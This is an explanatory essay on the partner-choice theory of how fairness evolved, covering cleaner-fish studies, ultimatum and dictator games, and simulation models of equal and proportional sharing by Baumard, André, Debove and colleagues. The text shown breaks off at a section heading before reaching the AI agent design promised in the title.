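# The Evolution of Fairness Through Partner Choice, and Its Bearing on the Design of AI Agents

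## What does the partner-choice account of fairness claim?

The partner-choice account of fairness is a theory in evolutionary psychology, the study of how natural selection shaped the mind. It claims that people care about dividing the gains and burdens of joint work fairly because their ancestors could choose whom to cooperate with. Those who kept too much for themselves lost their partners to more generous rivals, while those who gave too much away found partners easily, but their partners exploited them. Selection therefore favoured people who shared both gains and burdens impartially. *A mutualistic approach to morality* (Baumard, André and Sperber, 2013) sets out the theory in full.

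Suppose two people hunt together, put in the same work and bring home twelve kilograms of meat. If the one who butchers it keeps nine, the other has good reason to hunt with somebody else next time, as long as somebody else would split the meat evenly. If the butcher keeps only three, the companion will come back, but the butcher could get twice as much by splitting evenly with someone else. Six and six is the only division that neither hunter can improve on by going elsewhere. By the same reasoning, unequal work should bring unequal shares. A hunter who puts in three times as much effort as a partner should get three times as much meat, because otherwise that hunter would do better to take the easier role in three other hunts. The theory therefore predicts equality (the same share for everyone) only between people who contribute equally, and otherwise equity (shares in proportion to contributions).

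### The missing contract

Baumard and colleagues begin with a puzzle about moral judgments in general. People have firm views about how much is owed or deserved, as if everyone concerned had bargained over the terms beforehand. Most would agree, for example, that one may owe a beggar a few coins but not half of one's wealth, and that a year in prison is too long for stealing an apple and too short for murder. Philosophers from Hobbes to Rawls have described morality as this kind of bargain, and their theories are known as contractualism.

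Nobody ever signed such a contract, so the comparison describes the pattern in people's judgments without explaining where it comes from. Baumard and colleagues compare this to a problem in biology before Darwin. Organisms look designed although nobody designed them, and natural selection turned out to explain why. In their theory, competition for partners explains why people judge fairness as if they had agreed to a contract. The contractualist philosophers John Rawls and David Gauthier had already suggested that natural selection produced the sense of fairness, and in their 2013 article Baumard and colleagues try to explain how it did.

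### Cooperation that benefits both sides

In 1964, the biologist William Hamilton classified social acts by whether they raise or lower the fitness (roughly, the reproductive success) of the actor and the recipient. Later authors named the last of the four combinations.

| Effect on the actor | Effect on the recipient | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Cost | Selfishness |
| Cost | Benefit | Altruism |
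| Cost | Cost | Spite |
| Benefit | Benefit | Mutualism |

Cooperation is any social behaviour that benefits the recipient, so it can be altruistic or mutualistic. Much of the research on human cooperation before 2013 concentrated on altruism and treated morality as sacrifice. Baumard and colleagues emphasise mutualism, but allow that humans may well have moral dispositions of both kinds.

Mutualism requires that people benefit on average, not from every act. One example is a mutual insurance company, like the one Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752 to cover houses against fire. Every member pays in and only those whose houses burn get anything out, yet each member benefits on average from joining. Driving home a friend who has lost the car keys works similarly. It takes the driver little effort and helps the friend a lot, and a person who lives among people with that habit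 gains more from it over time than they give up. Driving the same friend home every day does not bring the driver this net benefit, and few people think they owe it.

Fairness also differs from fondness. Parents favour their own children, and friends favour one another, at the expense of outsiders. A fair person gives others their due even without any particular interest in their welfare, so explaining parental love or friendship is not enough to explain fairness.

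The meaning of "mutualism" varies between fields. Biologists such as Redouan Bshary and Ronald Noë use it only for help between different species and call help within a species "cooperation". The 2013 article applies the term within a species, for example to two human hunters who share their catch.

### Leaving and punishing

Even when both sides gain from cooperating, each may gain more by cheating. An individual can respond to a cheat in two ways. Partner control means withholding cooperation or retaliating within the same relationship. Partner choice means leaving for another partner, and it also includes choosing partners in the first place. Both can be forms of reciprocity, because they make one's own cooperation depend on how others have behaved.

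Both happen on coral reefs. The cleaner wrasse, *Labroides dimidiatus*, is a small fish that keeps to a territory of a few cubic metres, called a cleaning station, where other fish (its "clients") come to have their parasites removed. The cleaner would rather eat the mucus that protects the client's skin, which is cheating because it harms the client. Some client species range over several stations, while others have access to only one. Bshary and Noë (2003), in *Biological Markets*, brought together observations of how both kinds of client respond to cheating. After a cleaner bit them, long-nosed parrotfish, which range widely, went to a different station for their next cleaning about 90 percent of the time. After a visit without such a conflict, they returned to the same cleaner 65 percent of the time. Resident clients, which cannot switch stations, more often than not chased the cleaner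 instead. The chase nearly always ended the cleaning, but at the next visit, usually a few minutes later, the cleaner typically did not cheat.

An animal that leaves a cheating partner, as the parrotfish does, benefits from its next partner, whatever happens to the first. This differs from punishment, in which an animal takes a loss now and recovers it only if the same partner treats it better later. Leaving can also discourage cheating, because the deserted cleaner loses a meal, but this effect is a by-product.

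An experiment confirmed that both responses change what cleaners do. In *Punishment and partner switching cause cooperative behaviour in a cleaning mutualism*, Bshary and Grutter (2005) fed 24 captive cleaners from plastic plates that held both prawn, which the fish much preferred, and a fish-flake mixture. For eight of the fish, the experimenters pulled the plate away whenever the fish ate prawn, as if a client had fled. For another eight, they chased the fish around the tank with the plate instead. The last eight, the control group, could eat as they liked. After six training sessions, the first two groups ate significantly less prawn than before, even from a plate that no longer reacted, while the control group went from 92 percent prawn to 100 percent. The groups were small, but practice with the plates alone cannot explain why they shifted in opposite directions. Bshary and Grutter call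 both responses "partner control", whereas Baumard and colleagues reserve the term for what happens within a relationship.

Both partner choice and force affect how cleaner fish treat their clients. Bshary and Noë compared resident and wide-ranging clients of similar size and found no significant difference in how often cleaners cheated them. Cleaners hardly ever cheated predatory clients, which could eat them. But the freedom to leave did get clients faster service. When a resident and a wide-ranging client arrived at the same moment, the cleaner attended to the wide-ranging one first in 65 of 66 observations. *The interplay between satiation and temptation drives cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus foraging* (Triki, Li Richter and colleagues, 2025) discusses an earlier field study in which researchers removed half of the cleaners. Cleaning became scarce, but the remaining cleaners did not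 cheat more. The paper's own experiments suggest that this is partly because well-fed cleaners cheat less as long as the temptation is low.

For a theory of fairness, the important difference between the two sorts of client is that only the parrotfish has an outside option, meaning something it could expect to gain elsewhere by refusing the present interaction. Baumard and colleagues argue that partner control can keep two parties cooperating but cannot settle how they divide the proceeds. If the weaker party's only alternative to one kilogram of meat out of twelve is no meat, it does better to accept the one kilogram, so the stronger party can dictate terms. Once the weaker party can join another hunt, a partner has to offer about as much as that hunt would bring. However, Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025) point out in *Repeated games with partner choice* that the freedom to leave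 limits how well partners can discipline each other, since anyone can end the relationship and start again with someone new.

Choosing a partner is more useful when the chooser knows something about the candidates. Reputation here means what others know or believe about how someone has treated past partners. Reef fish act on it. Client fish that had apparently watched a cleaner finish a peaceful inspection almost always invited it to inspect them too, while those that had watched a conflict rarely did. People can also learn through gossip about partners they have never observed. *The benefits of being seen to help others* (Roberts, Raihani and colleagues, 2021) describes how a reputation for helping can lead third parties to favour the helper later, which makes the reputation worth building. Baumard and colleagues cite medieval European traders and Jewish jewellers in New York, who exchanged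 very valuable goods without any binding institution to enforce the deal, but risked finding no one to trade with if they cheated.

### Where the idea came from

Robert Trivers's *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971) showed how selection could work against individuals who take help and never return it. Its three cases were cleaner fish, the warning cries of birds, and human reciprocity. Trivers asked why a predatory fish does not swallow its cleaner at the end of a session, and proposed that regular cleaning by the same cleaner is worth more to the predator than one meal.

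Ten years later Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton gave reciprocity its standard model, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Axelrod and Hamilton ran computer tournaments between strategies for this game. The winner, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. This is partner control in a pure form, since a player can respond to a defector by defecting but cannot switch partners.

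Noë and Hammerstein (1994), in a paper also titled *Biological markets*, focus on the comparison of partners. A biological market is a setting in which organisms compete to be chosen as partners by what they offer. Their model assumes that competitors for a partner outbid one another instead of fighting over access, and that nobody can take what the partner offers by force, so the partner has to consent. Bshary and Noë describe a case that shows why the second assumption matters. Female baboons like to handle other females' infants, and they groom the mother in exchange. They groom for longer when there are few infants in the group, as supply and demand would suggest, but the amount also depends on whether the mother outranks the visitor, because the possibility of force changes how much grooming is exchanged for access to the infant.

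In the 1994 model, one class of trader offers something of fixed value and the other decides how much to give in return. When the second class is much more numerous and offers are easy to compare, selection favours choosiness in the first class and high offers from the second. When offers are hard to compare, an outcome with no choosiness and poor offers can also be stable. Neither outcome is fair in any ordinary sense, and in the first the plentiful class gives more only because it is plentiful. A market therefore leads to fair division only if, as Baumard and colleagues assume, the parties have the same opportunities outside the interaction, however unequal their strength within it.

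Roberts (1998), in *Competitive altruism*, argued that if individuals differ in generosity and others can choose among them, generosity may escalate as each tries to look like the better partner. This is somewhat at odds with a theory in which people settle on fair shares. The reply in the 2013 article is that anyone who offers more than the going rate ends up exploited. How far that reply holds depends on how much a good partner is worth, which is a question for the formal models. André and Baumard published two of these in 2011, *The evolution of fairness in a biological market* and *Social opportunities and the evolution of fairness*, and the 2013 article, written with Sperber, built a general theory of morality on them. The group has kept revising the theory. André (2022), in *Moral cognition as a Nash product maximizer*, started from the premise that selection favours people who look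 like good investments to a potential partner, and that they must weigh the immediate gain from each interaction against its effect on their reputation.

### Two games, and two kinds of explanation

Much of the evidence on fairness comes from two laboratory games. In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, say $10, with a second player, the responder. Both get their proposed shares if the responder accepts, and nothing if the responder refuses. A purely selfish responder would accept any amount above zero, so a selfish proposer who knew the responder was selfish would offer the smallest amount possible. In the dictator game, one player decides how much to give the other, who cannot refuse. A selfish dictator would give nothing.

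Real players behave differently. In ultimatum games, offers at or near half are common, and responders often refuse very low offers even though refusing costs them money. In dictator games, most dictators give something. When Cherry and colleagues ran the ordinary version of the dictator game in 2002, only 19 percent of dictators kept everything when the sum was $10, and 15 percent when it was $40, a study that Baumard and colleagues cite.

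These results seem at first to count against the partner-choice account. The games are typically anonymous, and the experimenter does not know what any individual decided, so a dictator cannot attract a partner by being generous. A responder who rejects $1 has no better offer to take instead. If people shared fairly only to be chosen as partners, they should not do so in these games.

The answer depends on the difference between why a trait evolved and how it works in the mind. Biologists call the first explanation ultimate and the second proximate. Sweet things taste good because a liking for sugar once helped people find energy-rich food, but someone eating a peach is not thinking about energy. Similarly, a sense of fairness could have evolved because people competed for partners, even if nobody shares in order to win partners. Baumard and colleagues propose that it evolved in two steps.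 At first, people shared fairly out of calculation, because greedy partners lost out. Later, as people became better at telling a calculating partner from a sincere one, selection favoured those who cared about fairness for its own sake, and such a person may well leave half the money for a stranger.

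## Why would the freedom to change partners lead to fair shares?

Two hunters who have nobody else to hunt with might bring home twelve kilograms of meat together, but only one kilogram of small game each if they hunted alone. One of them has always kept nine kilograms and would rather stay at home for a while than accept less. The other gets three, which is still three times what hunting alone would bring, so it makes sense to go along. If this second hunter refuses to come for less than three, the first has no reason to hold out for ten. Neither can do better by changing habits while the other does not, so the arrangement can last for years. The same reasoning supports eight and four, six and six, or three and nine with the positions reversed. Any split can last if it leaves both hunters with more than the one kilogram they could catch alone.

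If the same players meet repeatedly and care enough about future meetings, any possible division that gives each more than they could secure without the other can be an equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Game theorists call this the folk theorem because it circulated among them before anyone published it. Tit-for-tat and similar strategies can therefore explain why the two hunters keep hunting together, but they leave the size of the shares almost completely open. Baumard and colleagues point out that when people have no alternatives, their contribution need not affect what they receive.

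Theorists have proposed several solutions. Binmore (2006), an economist, argues that fairness norms evolved as a way to select one of the infinitely many efficient equilibria. According to RISC's *The evolution of mutual benefits and fairness. Why are humans special?* (2012), a talk abstract from a French information service for cognitive science, influential authors have held that solving the problem almost unavoidably requires group selection, meaning competition between whole groups. The talk itself argues that the theorem relies on the wrong comparison. It matters to a hunter whether this hunt is better than another hunt, possibly with somebody else, not whether it is better than being alone.

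*Adaptive parsimony as an evolutionary solution to the equilibrium selection problem* (André, 2023) offers an explanation that does not start from outside options. Many equilibria exist only because strategies can be arbitrary, meaning that each is beneficial only because others use it. A later version of the paper, *Evolutionary parsimony*, argues that evolution builds strategies gradually, mostly from mutations with small effects, and that this rules out many of the equilibria a theorist could design from scratch.

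If nothing else determines how two partners divide what they gain, power is likely to. Someone who can commit to a demand first, as the proposer does in the ultimatum game, leaves the other to choose between a little and nothing. In that game, natural selection would lead to the same outcome as selfish calculation. Responders would accept any offer, and proposers would keep almost everything.

### What a new partner is worth

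Now suppose that the responder can turn down an offer and look for somebody else. Two strangers meet and can produce one pie together. Chance makes one of them the proposer, who names the split, and the other the responder, who accepts it or walks away. Chance assigns the roles again each time someone meets a new partner. The numbers that follow are hypothetical.

A responder who is thinking of walking away needs to know what a new meeting is worth. Say that proposers everywhere keep a share *k* of the pie and give away the rest, 1 − *k*. At a new meeting the responder has an even chance of either role, so the average share is

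½ × *k* + ½ × (1 − *k*) = ½.

The *k* cancels out, so a new meeting is worth half a pie on average. This holds even in a population where proposers keep the whole pie, because someone who walks away may be the proposer next time.

Finding a new partner takes time, though, and some of the value is lost in the search. Let *d* be the fraction that survives. Walking away is then worth *d*/2, so a responder should refuse any share below *d*/2 and accept any share above it. The proposer does best by offering *d*/2. The responder gets 45 percent of the pie if *d* is 0.9, but only 10 percent if partners are hard to find and *d* is 0.2. As the loss from searching approaches zero, the offer approaches one half.

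Raising *d* from 0.2 to 0.9 changes only what the other person could get elsewhere. The proposer is no kinder and has the same power within the meeting. The proposer also doesn't want to break off the deal, since 55 percent now is better than starting again with somebody new.

André and Baumard used this reasoning in *Social opportunities and the evolution of fairness*, one of their two models from 2011. The idea that a subordinate's alternatives limit what a dominant individual can take was already present in economists' bargaining theory and in behavioural ecologists' models of how dominant animals share reproduction with subordinates. But in that earlier work the value of those alternatives was assumed, which could explain why the weaker party gets something, but not why it should get half. In André and Baumard's model here, the alternative is another meeting of the same kind, so its value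 follows from the model, and it is always half when individuals have equal chances of playing either role.

The model also resembles the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of two people who take turns making offers. In both, whoever rejects an offer may get to make the next one. Rubinstein's bargainers keep facing each other, whereas in the 2011 model the next offer involves a new partner. André and Baumard's other 2011 model, *The evolution of fairness in a biological market*, is built differently but leads to the same result.

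### If the roles never change

*k* cancels only if today's responder may be tomorrow's proposer. Suppose instead that some people are always proposers and others always responders, as when a few families own all the boats and everyone else can only crew. Suppose also that *d* is still 0.9 and that equal shares are the custom at first. A responder who refuses an offer will find another proposer who offers 50 percent, but the search uses up a tenth of the value. Leaving is therefore worth 45 percent, so a proposer can offer 45 percent and the responder should accept.

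Every proposer can work this out, and soon they all offer 45 percent. Leaving is then worth only 40.5 percent, so offers can fall to that, and then to about 36 percent. Nothing stops the decline before zero. Responders are free to leave, but leaving doesn't help them because they meet the same offer everywhere. This happens for any *d* below 1, however little responders lose by searching.

Responders do better if they can compare several offers before choosing. A boat owner who offers 10 percent then loses the crew to a neighbour who offers 11, who loses it to someone offering 12. How far the crew's share rises depends on how many owners and crews there are. Supply and demand then set the responders' share, as in Noë and Hammerstein's model of biological markets.

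Such a price can be above or below one half. *Fairness in the multi-proposer-multi-responder ultimatum game* (2025) analyses a single round in which several proposers compete for several responders. When the two groups are equally large, the equilibrium offer is about 58 percent, so the responders do slightly better than the proposers. If responders think that proposers are scarce, they may find it fair to accept less. So even equal numbers do not guarantee equal shares in a market with fixed roles. Shares become equal if people can change roles. Crew members who can build their own boats will do so until owning a boat and crewing pay the same.

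This bears on why competition for partners would stop at fair shares instead of pushing generosity ever higher, a problem raised by Roberts's argument about competitive altruism. Generosity escalates only when a chooser can compare candidates side by side and the candidates cannot become choosers themselves. When people meet one at a time and can end up in either role, an offer that matches the other person's alternatives is enough to be accepted, so no one needs to offer more. The partner-choice account therefore requires that people have similar prospects elsewhere, as well as the freedom to choose their partners. Debove, André and Baumard found in *Partner choice creates fairness in humans* (2015) that people in a laboratory divided fairly only when their outside options were equal.

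### Why the strong might share with the weak

People are rarely as interchangeable as the random draw of roles implies. Someone large and intimidating can dictate terms in most encounters, not just a random half of them. Weaker people would therefore seem to have worse alternatives and so get smaller shares, but people in many societies think that a weak partner who did half the work should get half the proceeds. Debove, Baumard and André (2015), in *Evolution of equal division among unequal partners*, investigated whether equal division survives when strength is a lasting trait.

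In their model, each individual is born strong or weak at random, regardless of its parent's strength, and stays that way for life. Solitary individuals meet at random in pairs, and one of the two becomes the proposer. A parameter sets how much strength affects who proposes, from not at all to the stronger one always proposing. Two equally strong individuals are equally likely to propose. Each individual inherits an offer and a minimum demand for every combination of its own strength and its partner's. Strong individuals can therefore evolve to offer a lot to each other and nothing to weak ones.

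If the responder accepts, the pair stays together for a while and cannot meet anyone else. If the responder refuses, both get nothing and go back to searching. Nobody has to negotiate, and an "offer" may also stand for a reputation from earlier partnerships.

The earlier illustration can show what to expect. Suppose that strong individuals always propose to weak ones, that half of the population is weak, and that *d* is again 0.9. Let *V* be what a weak individual can expect from a new meeting. Half the time the new partner is also weak, and then the weak individual gets half the pie on average, because either of them may propose. The other half of the time the partner is strong and offers only as much as a weak responder will just accept, which is 0.9 × *V*. This gives

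*V* = ½ × ½ + ½ × 0.9 × *V*,

so *V* is about 0.45, and the smallest share a weak responder should accept is 0.9 × 0.45, or about 41 percent. With random roles it was 45 percent. Being permanently on the wrong side of every encounter with the strong costs the weak only four percentage points. The same calculation with other values gives the following minimum shares.

| Value left after a search (*d*) | Roles assigned at random | Strong always propose, half are weak | Strong always propose, 5% are weak |
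|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 49.5% | 49% | 42% |
| 0.9 | 45% | 41% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 17% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 6% | under 1% |

When individuals lose almost nothing by leaving a partner, weak ones get close to half even if hardly anyone else is weak, because they can keep turning down strong partners until they meet someone like themselves. When they lose a lot by leaving, they have to accept what they are offered, and their share depends heavily on how many of the others are strong. The best opportunity matters, "not the average of the social opportunities," as the 2015 paper puts it, but only when individuals can wait for it.

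Computer simulations by Debove and colleagues show the same pattern. The simulations started with a population in which strong individuals offered weak ones nothing, and ran for 8,000 generations, with the stronger partner always proposing the division. How easy it was to change partners depended on two rates: how quickly solitary individuals met, and how quickly pairs split up. When the rate of meeting was a hundred times the rate of splitting, a new partner was easy to find and worth being picky about, since the partnership would last. Offers from the strong to the weak then rose to nearly half, as high as their offers to one another. When the rate of meeting was a hundredth of the rate of splitting, offers to the weak stayed very low. When changing partners was easy, the near-equal division also held with only 5 percent of the population weak, with strength varying continuously rather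 than in two grades, and in populations as small as 50.

The result depends mainly on the assumption that strength works only inside a pair. A strong individual can dictate the terms of an encounter but cannot stop weak individuals from leaving or from cooperating with each other. Debove and colleagues acknowledge that fairness could not evolve in the model if the strong could force others to interact with them. They reply that this kind of force takes a lot of time. Taking meat from someone requires one fight, while cutting someone off from all other partners requires watching them constantly, which leaves little time for producing anything.

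That reply seems plausible for a single strong man in a small camp, but less so for a group of allies who guard together or for someone who controls a resource that others cannot do without. Debove and colleagues speculate that limited partner choice could help explain slavery and despotism in some farming and herding societies, and inequality under modern monopolies.

The model also assumes that every pair produces a pie of the same size, so two weak individuals do as well together as a weak and a strong one. Debove and colleagues think this may be roughly true of humans, who cooperate in so many ways that physical strength is often unimportant, but less true of other animals. In many species a strong ally brings protection, territory or food that two weak animals could not get for themselves. Because strength then adds to the pie rather than only helping an animal seize it, the weak partner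 has no equally good alternative and the strong one can keep more.

### From equal shares to proportional shares

Most models of the evolution of fairness explain only equal division. *Models of the evolution of fairness in the ultimatum game* (2016) reviews 36 models that offer many rival explanations, but fair shares in the ultimatum game are equal because nobody has worked for the money. When people have worked for it, they commonly divide it in proportion to what each contributed. Aristotle expressed this rule as an equality of ratios, in which each person's reward divided by their contribution is the same. In *On the evolutionary origins of equity* (2017), Debove, Baumard and André tested whether partner choice could produce this rule too. They knew of only one other formal study of the question, by Takesue, which appeared at about the same time.

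The 2017 simulation follows 500 individuals. Each is randomly assigned a low or high productivity at birth, and produces 1 or 2 units of resources per unit of time, respectively, when cooperating. Offspring do not inherit productivity, so every generation contains both kinds. They do inherit eight numbers. Four set the fraction of the joint product that an individual gives its partner, one for each pairing of its own productivity with the partner's. The other four set the smallest fraction it will accept in each pairing. All eight start at zero, so individuals in the first generation give their partners nothing and accept any offer.

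The simulation has two kinds of event: two single individuals meet, or a cooperating pair splits up. The program randomly draws the time until the next event, then draws which kind it is, with odds that depend on the encounter rate, the split rate and the number of single individuals. When two individuals meet, the program randomly picks one to be the divider. The other knows what fraction the divider gives to individuals of its kind, compares it with its own minimum, and accepts or refuses. If it accepts, the two produce the sum of their productivities per unit of time until they split up. If it refuses, both remain single and gain nothing.

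After 500 units of time, everyone reproduces and dies. The more resources an individual has collected relative to the average, the more offspring it has. Each inherited number has a 0.2 percent chance of mutating, usually by a small amount. The program then picks 500 of the offspring at random to form the next generation.

Only the encounter rate differs between the conditions where changing partners is easy and those where it is hard. The split rate is 0.01, so a partnership lasts 100 units of time on average. At the highest encounter rate, 1, an individual without a partner meets someone after about half a unit on average. Refusing a bad offer therefore means waiting about half a unit, while accepting it means keeping the bad terms for about 100 units. In this condition, the fractions rose over the generations and settled at the following levels.

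| Who divides | Who accepts or refuses | Joint product | Share the divider gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low productivity | High productivity | 3 | 66% |
| High productivity | Low productivity | 3 | 33% |
| High productivity | High productivity | 4 | 50% |
| Low productivity | Low productivity | 2 | 50% |

These shares satisfy Aristotle's rule. In a mixed pair, the high-productivity individual contributes 2 of the 3 units and gets two thirds of the total, no matter who divides it. The mathematical version of the model, in which individuals lose almost nothing by leaving a partner, gives the same figures.

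When changing partners was difficult, the shares stayed low in every pairing. Low-productivity dividers kept most of what a mixed pair produced even though they had contributed only a third of it. Some of this contrast is unsurprising because the extreme cases are so extreme. At the lowest encounter rate listed, 0.0001, the formula for encounters implies only about 25 meetings among all 500 individuals in a lifetime. Most of them would never meet anybody, and an individual who refused its one partner would almost certainly die without cooperating. The intermediate values that Debove and colleagues tried are more informative. Shares of 66 percent appeared only when encounters were frequent compared with break-ups, so changing partners has to be easy, and not merely possible, to produce fair shares.

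### A rule for partners never met before

With two levels of productivity, evolution only has to find the right value for each of four pairings, which it could do without producing a general rule. Real people's productivity varies by degrees, so no list of inherited values could cover every combination.

Debove and colleagues therefore ran further simulations in which productivity could take any value between 1 and 2, and two small neural networks replaced the inherited numbers. A neural network here is a chain of simple calculations whose connections can be stronger or weaker. Each network took the individual's own productivity and the other's as inputs, passed them through five intermediate units, and output a fraction. One network's output set how much to give, and the other's set how much to demand. Individuals inherited the strengths of the connections, which started out random, so selection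 could act only on the relation between contributions and shares, not on any particular share.

Debove and colleagues examined 15,000 individuals from 30 separate runs after 8,000 generations. Each individual's network set a higher demand the more productive the individual was and the less productive its partner was, in line with their relative contributions. Over a lifetime, individuals earned on average an amount equal to their productivity. For example, an individual with a productivity of 1.5 who met one with a productivity of 1 would expect about 60 percent of the product, even if neither had met such a partner before.

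The networks had to produce sensible shares for combinations that were new to them, which addresses the worry about four lucky numbers. But this does not show that human minds contain anything similar. Five intermediate units are enough to learn a smooth relation between two numbers, and the simulation supplied both numbers without error. People have to judge each person's contribution themselves, and they often disagree.

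### Why both effort and talent earn more

The proportional shares follow from opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative a person gives up by making a choice. Two high-productivity individuals who cooperate produce 4 units, an average of 2 each, so a high-productivity individual should refuse to join a low-productivity one for less than 2. Two low-productivity individuals produce 2 units, an average of 1 each, so a low-productivity individual should not accept less than 1 from anyone. A mixed pair produces 3 units, so the only division both should accept gives 2 to the more productive partner and 1 to the less productive one.

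Giving away 2 units is enough for the low-productivity partner in a mixed pair to be accepted. Giving away 2.5 to become more popular would leave this partner with less than another low-productivity individual would have provided. Debove and colleagues describe equity as a compromise between the pressure to remain acceptable to others and the pressure to avoid exploitation.

This arithmetic works because the joint product is the sum of what the two individuals bring, which is not true of many kinds of human cooperation. Suppose that a good tracker and a good archer would get 2 units and 1 unit with partners of their own kind, but make 4 units together. Each can still insist on what they would get elsewhere, but that leaves one unit over, and the argument so far doesn't determine who should have it. If archers are scarce, they may be able to claim it, and then shares again reflect supply and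 demand as well as contributions. If a mixed pair made only 2.5 units, it could not meet both partners' minimum demands, and the more productive individuals would do better to stick to their own kind. The simulations support proportional shares for work in which contributions add up, and extending the result to teams whose members need each other would take further models. André, Debove and colleagues (2022) approach the general problem of dividing gains through the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula from bargaining theory.

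The argument about opportunity cost covers effort as well as talent, but for somewhat different reasons. A person can divide effort among several activities. Baumard and colleagues compare this to the marginal value theorem from the study of foraging, which holds that an animal should divide its time so that the last hour spent on any activity brings the same return. Similarly, the hunter in the earlier example could take the easier role in three other hunts, and so will not do the harder work for less than three times the meat.

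Talent is different because its owner cannot divide it among partnerships and brings all of it to each one. Any venture that a talented hunter joins has at least one talented member, while hunters without the talent often end up in ventures that have none. The talented hunter therefore has better alternatives on average, and will join only for a larger share. Baumard and colleagues predict that shares should be exactly proportional to effort, but for skills they predict only that shares should rise with quality and rarity. The 2017 simulations produce exact proportionality for talent as well, because they measure talent as output that is added to the partner's. Debove and colleagues ran another set in which individuals differed in the time they invested instead of in their productivity, and the evolved shares were again proportional to contributions.

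In the models of both talent and strength, chance gives some individuals an advantage at birth that they have done nothing to deserve. Productive individuals end up with a larger share, while strong individuals get almost no benefit from their strength. This is because others lose something when a productive partner leaves, and that partner has good alternatives, since productive people are also worth more to each other. When a strong individual leaves, others lose only a partner who claims the larger share. Desert plays no part in this account, and people would not need any prior idea of merit for selection to produce shares that look like rewards for it.

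### What the models leave out

Everyone in these simulations knows exactly how a potential partner divides things with individuals of their own kind. Debove and colleagues do not model how anyone learns this, and they name this as the first limitation of the 2017 study. In reality, people rely on memory and gossip, and both can be wrong. The assumption matters because someone who accepts a partner because of a false reputation is stuck with that partner until the pair splits up. Dividers in the simulation also always give the exact share their reputation indicates, so they cannot attract a partner with good terms and then change the terms.

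The population also has no structure, so any individual may meet any other, whereas hunter-gatherers live in camps and families that limit whom they can reach. Such limits could reduce the number of alternatives, and the share a responder can insist on falls quickly as alternatives become harder to find. In both models, strength and productivity are also reassigned in each generation. If strength were heritable, individuals might evolve to invest more in it, and Debove and colleagues leave open how that would affect fairness.

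All of the models are about how two people divide something they have produced together. They do not cover helping someone who has nothing to offer in return, keeping a promise, or sharing among a large group. Debove and colleagues suggest that the sense of fairness may be a mechanism for compensating other people's opportunity costs while keeping one's own low, but they note that this description comes only from models of dividing things and might not fit other situations.

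The simulations also cannot show whether fairness evolved through genes or customs, because the inherited numbers could equally represent habits that people copy from their more successful neighbours, with the same equations. Debove and colleagues accept that theory alone will not settle the question. They favour a biological explanation partly because children react to unequal treatment as early as 12 months of age, and partly because researchers have found proportional sharing in many cultures.

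They also mention an observation that does not fit the model well: hunter-gatherers often share meat widely, in a way that does not seem to follow what each person contributed to the hunt. One explanation they offer is that a family that has eaten enough gains little from more meat, and so has little reason to insist on its share. Another is that good hunters do receive more, but later and in a different form, such as a central place in their community's social network. There is some evidence that generous hunters and hard workers hold such positions. But if any later benefit can count as a return for any earlier contribution, it is hard to say what pattern of sharing would contradict the model, unless researchers measure both over a long period.

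## Why would selection favour a sincere concern for fairness?

The simulated individuals in the partner-choice models have no motives, and they treat every partner of the same kind alike. Unlike them, a person can share fairly while others are watching and keep everything when nobody will find out. Anyone who did this well would attract as many partners as someone who was always fair, and would also profit from every chance to cheat in secret. Selection for fair shares might therefore seem to favour clever egoists over fair-minded people.

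Such egoists exist. Baumard and colleagues give the example of intelligent sociopaths, who bargain, make concessions and can be generous, but never give anything up unless they expect to gain more in return. Most people, by contrast, commonly respect other people's interests even in anonymous experiments, where they gain nothing by it. Critics had cited this as evidence against theories of mutual benefit, along with people's readiness to help strangers and to punish cheats at their own expense.

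### From calculating to caring

In the 2013 article's two-step answer, selection first favours calculated fairness, where people share fairly whenever it benefits them. Once everyone does this, a good record no longer distinguishes one candidate from another, and people choosing a partner want to know how candidates will behave when cheating would benefit them more. Competition to be chosen then favours people who value fairness for its own sake.

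A general willingness to share helps an individual only if others have it too, because a lone sharer among people who never return anything just gives things away. But a sincere concern for fairness can start with one individual once everyone else already cooperates and is looking for good partners, because they will choose that individual more often.

Baumard and colleagues describe two hypothetical candidates for a partnership, Ann and Bob. Both have been reliable as far as anyone knows. Bob respects other people's interests when it serves his own, and Ann does so because she thinks it right. Sooner or later a chance to gain by cheating a partner will come up, and Ann is less likely than Bob to take it, so anyone who knew their motives would choose her.

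If Bob never slips, however, his record looks the same as hers, so the argument depends on how hard it is for him to avoid slipping. If he makes one mistake, such as cheating in front of a witness he has not noticed, he can lose the trust of the person he cheated. People who have never dealt with him then hear about it through gossip.

Suppose Bob's future partnerships are worth 100 units to him, he would lose them all if anyone exposed him, and each chance to cheat in secret brings 2 units. Over twenty chances, a 1 percent risk of exposure each time gives him about an 18 percent risk of losing the 100 units, and cheating is worth it. If the risk is 5 percent each time, the total risk is about 64 percent, and his expected loss of 64 units is more than the 40 units he could gain at most. Bob has to tell these two levels of risk apart repeatedly, often on the spot. Ann gives up the 2 units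 each time but doesn't have to work anything out. Baumard and colleagues conclude that being genuinely moral may well be the most efficient way to keep a good reputation.

This part of the argument does not require anyone to know what Bob is thinking. But it does not fully explain why anyone would care about fairness, because a cautious Bob could decide never to cheat and would then behave like Ann without sharing her values. Selection favours caring about fairness only if caring makes it easier to stick to never cheating, or if other people can tell who cares.

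Baumard and colleagues think that people can often recognise a sincere concern for fairness, because motives show in behaviour. They cite a 2000 experiment by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, in which participants judged a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a boy's life and saving the hospital $1 million. Participants thought best of an administrator who quickly chose the boy, and disapproved of one who decided slowly, even if the boy lived. When the choice was between the lives of two boys, they preferred an administrator who decided slowly, whichever boy survived. So people judge how someone reached a decision as well as its outcome. But the administrator was fictional, and a real one who knew what observers wanted could hurry or hesitate on purpose. The experiment did not test how well people detect motives that others are trying to hide.

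Partner choice should also influence which motives evolve. Baumard and colleagues imagine an altruist who would sacrifice everything, including what belongs to a partner, for the greater good of the group. Some philosophers might admire such a person, but few people would want to go into business with one. Partner choice favours people who can be trusted to give others their due. Piety or sexual purity would need a different explanation.

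### Emotions as a guarantee

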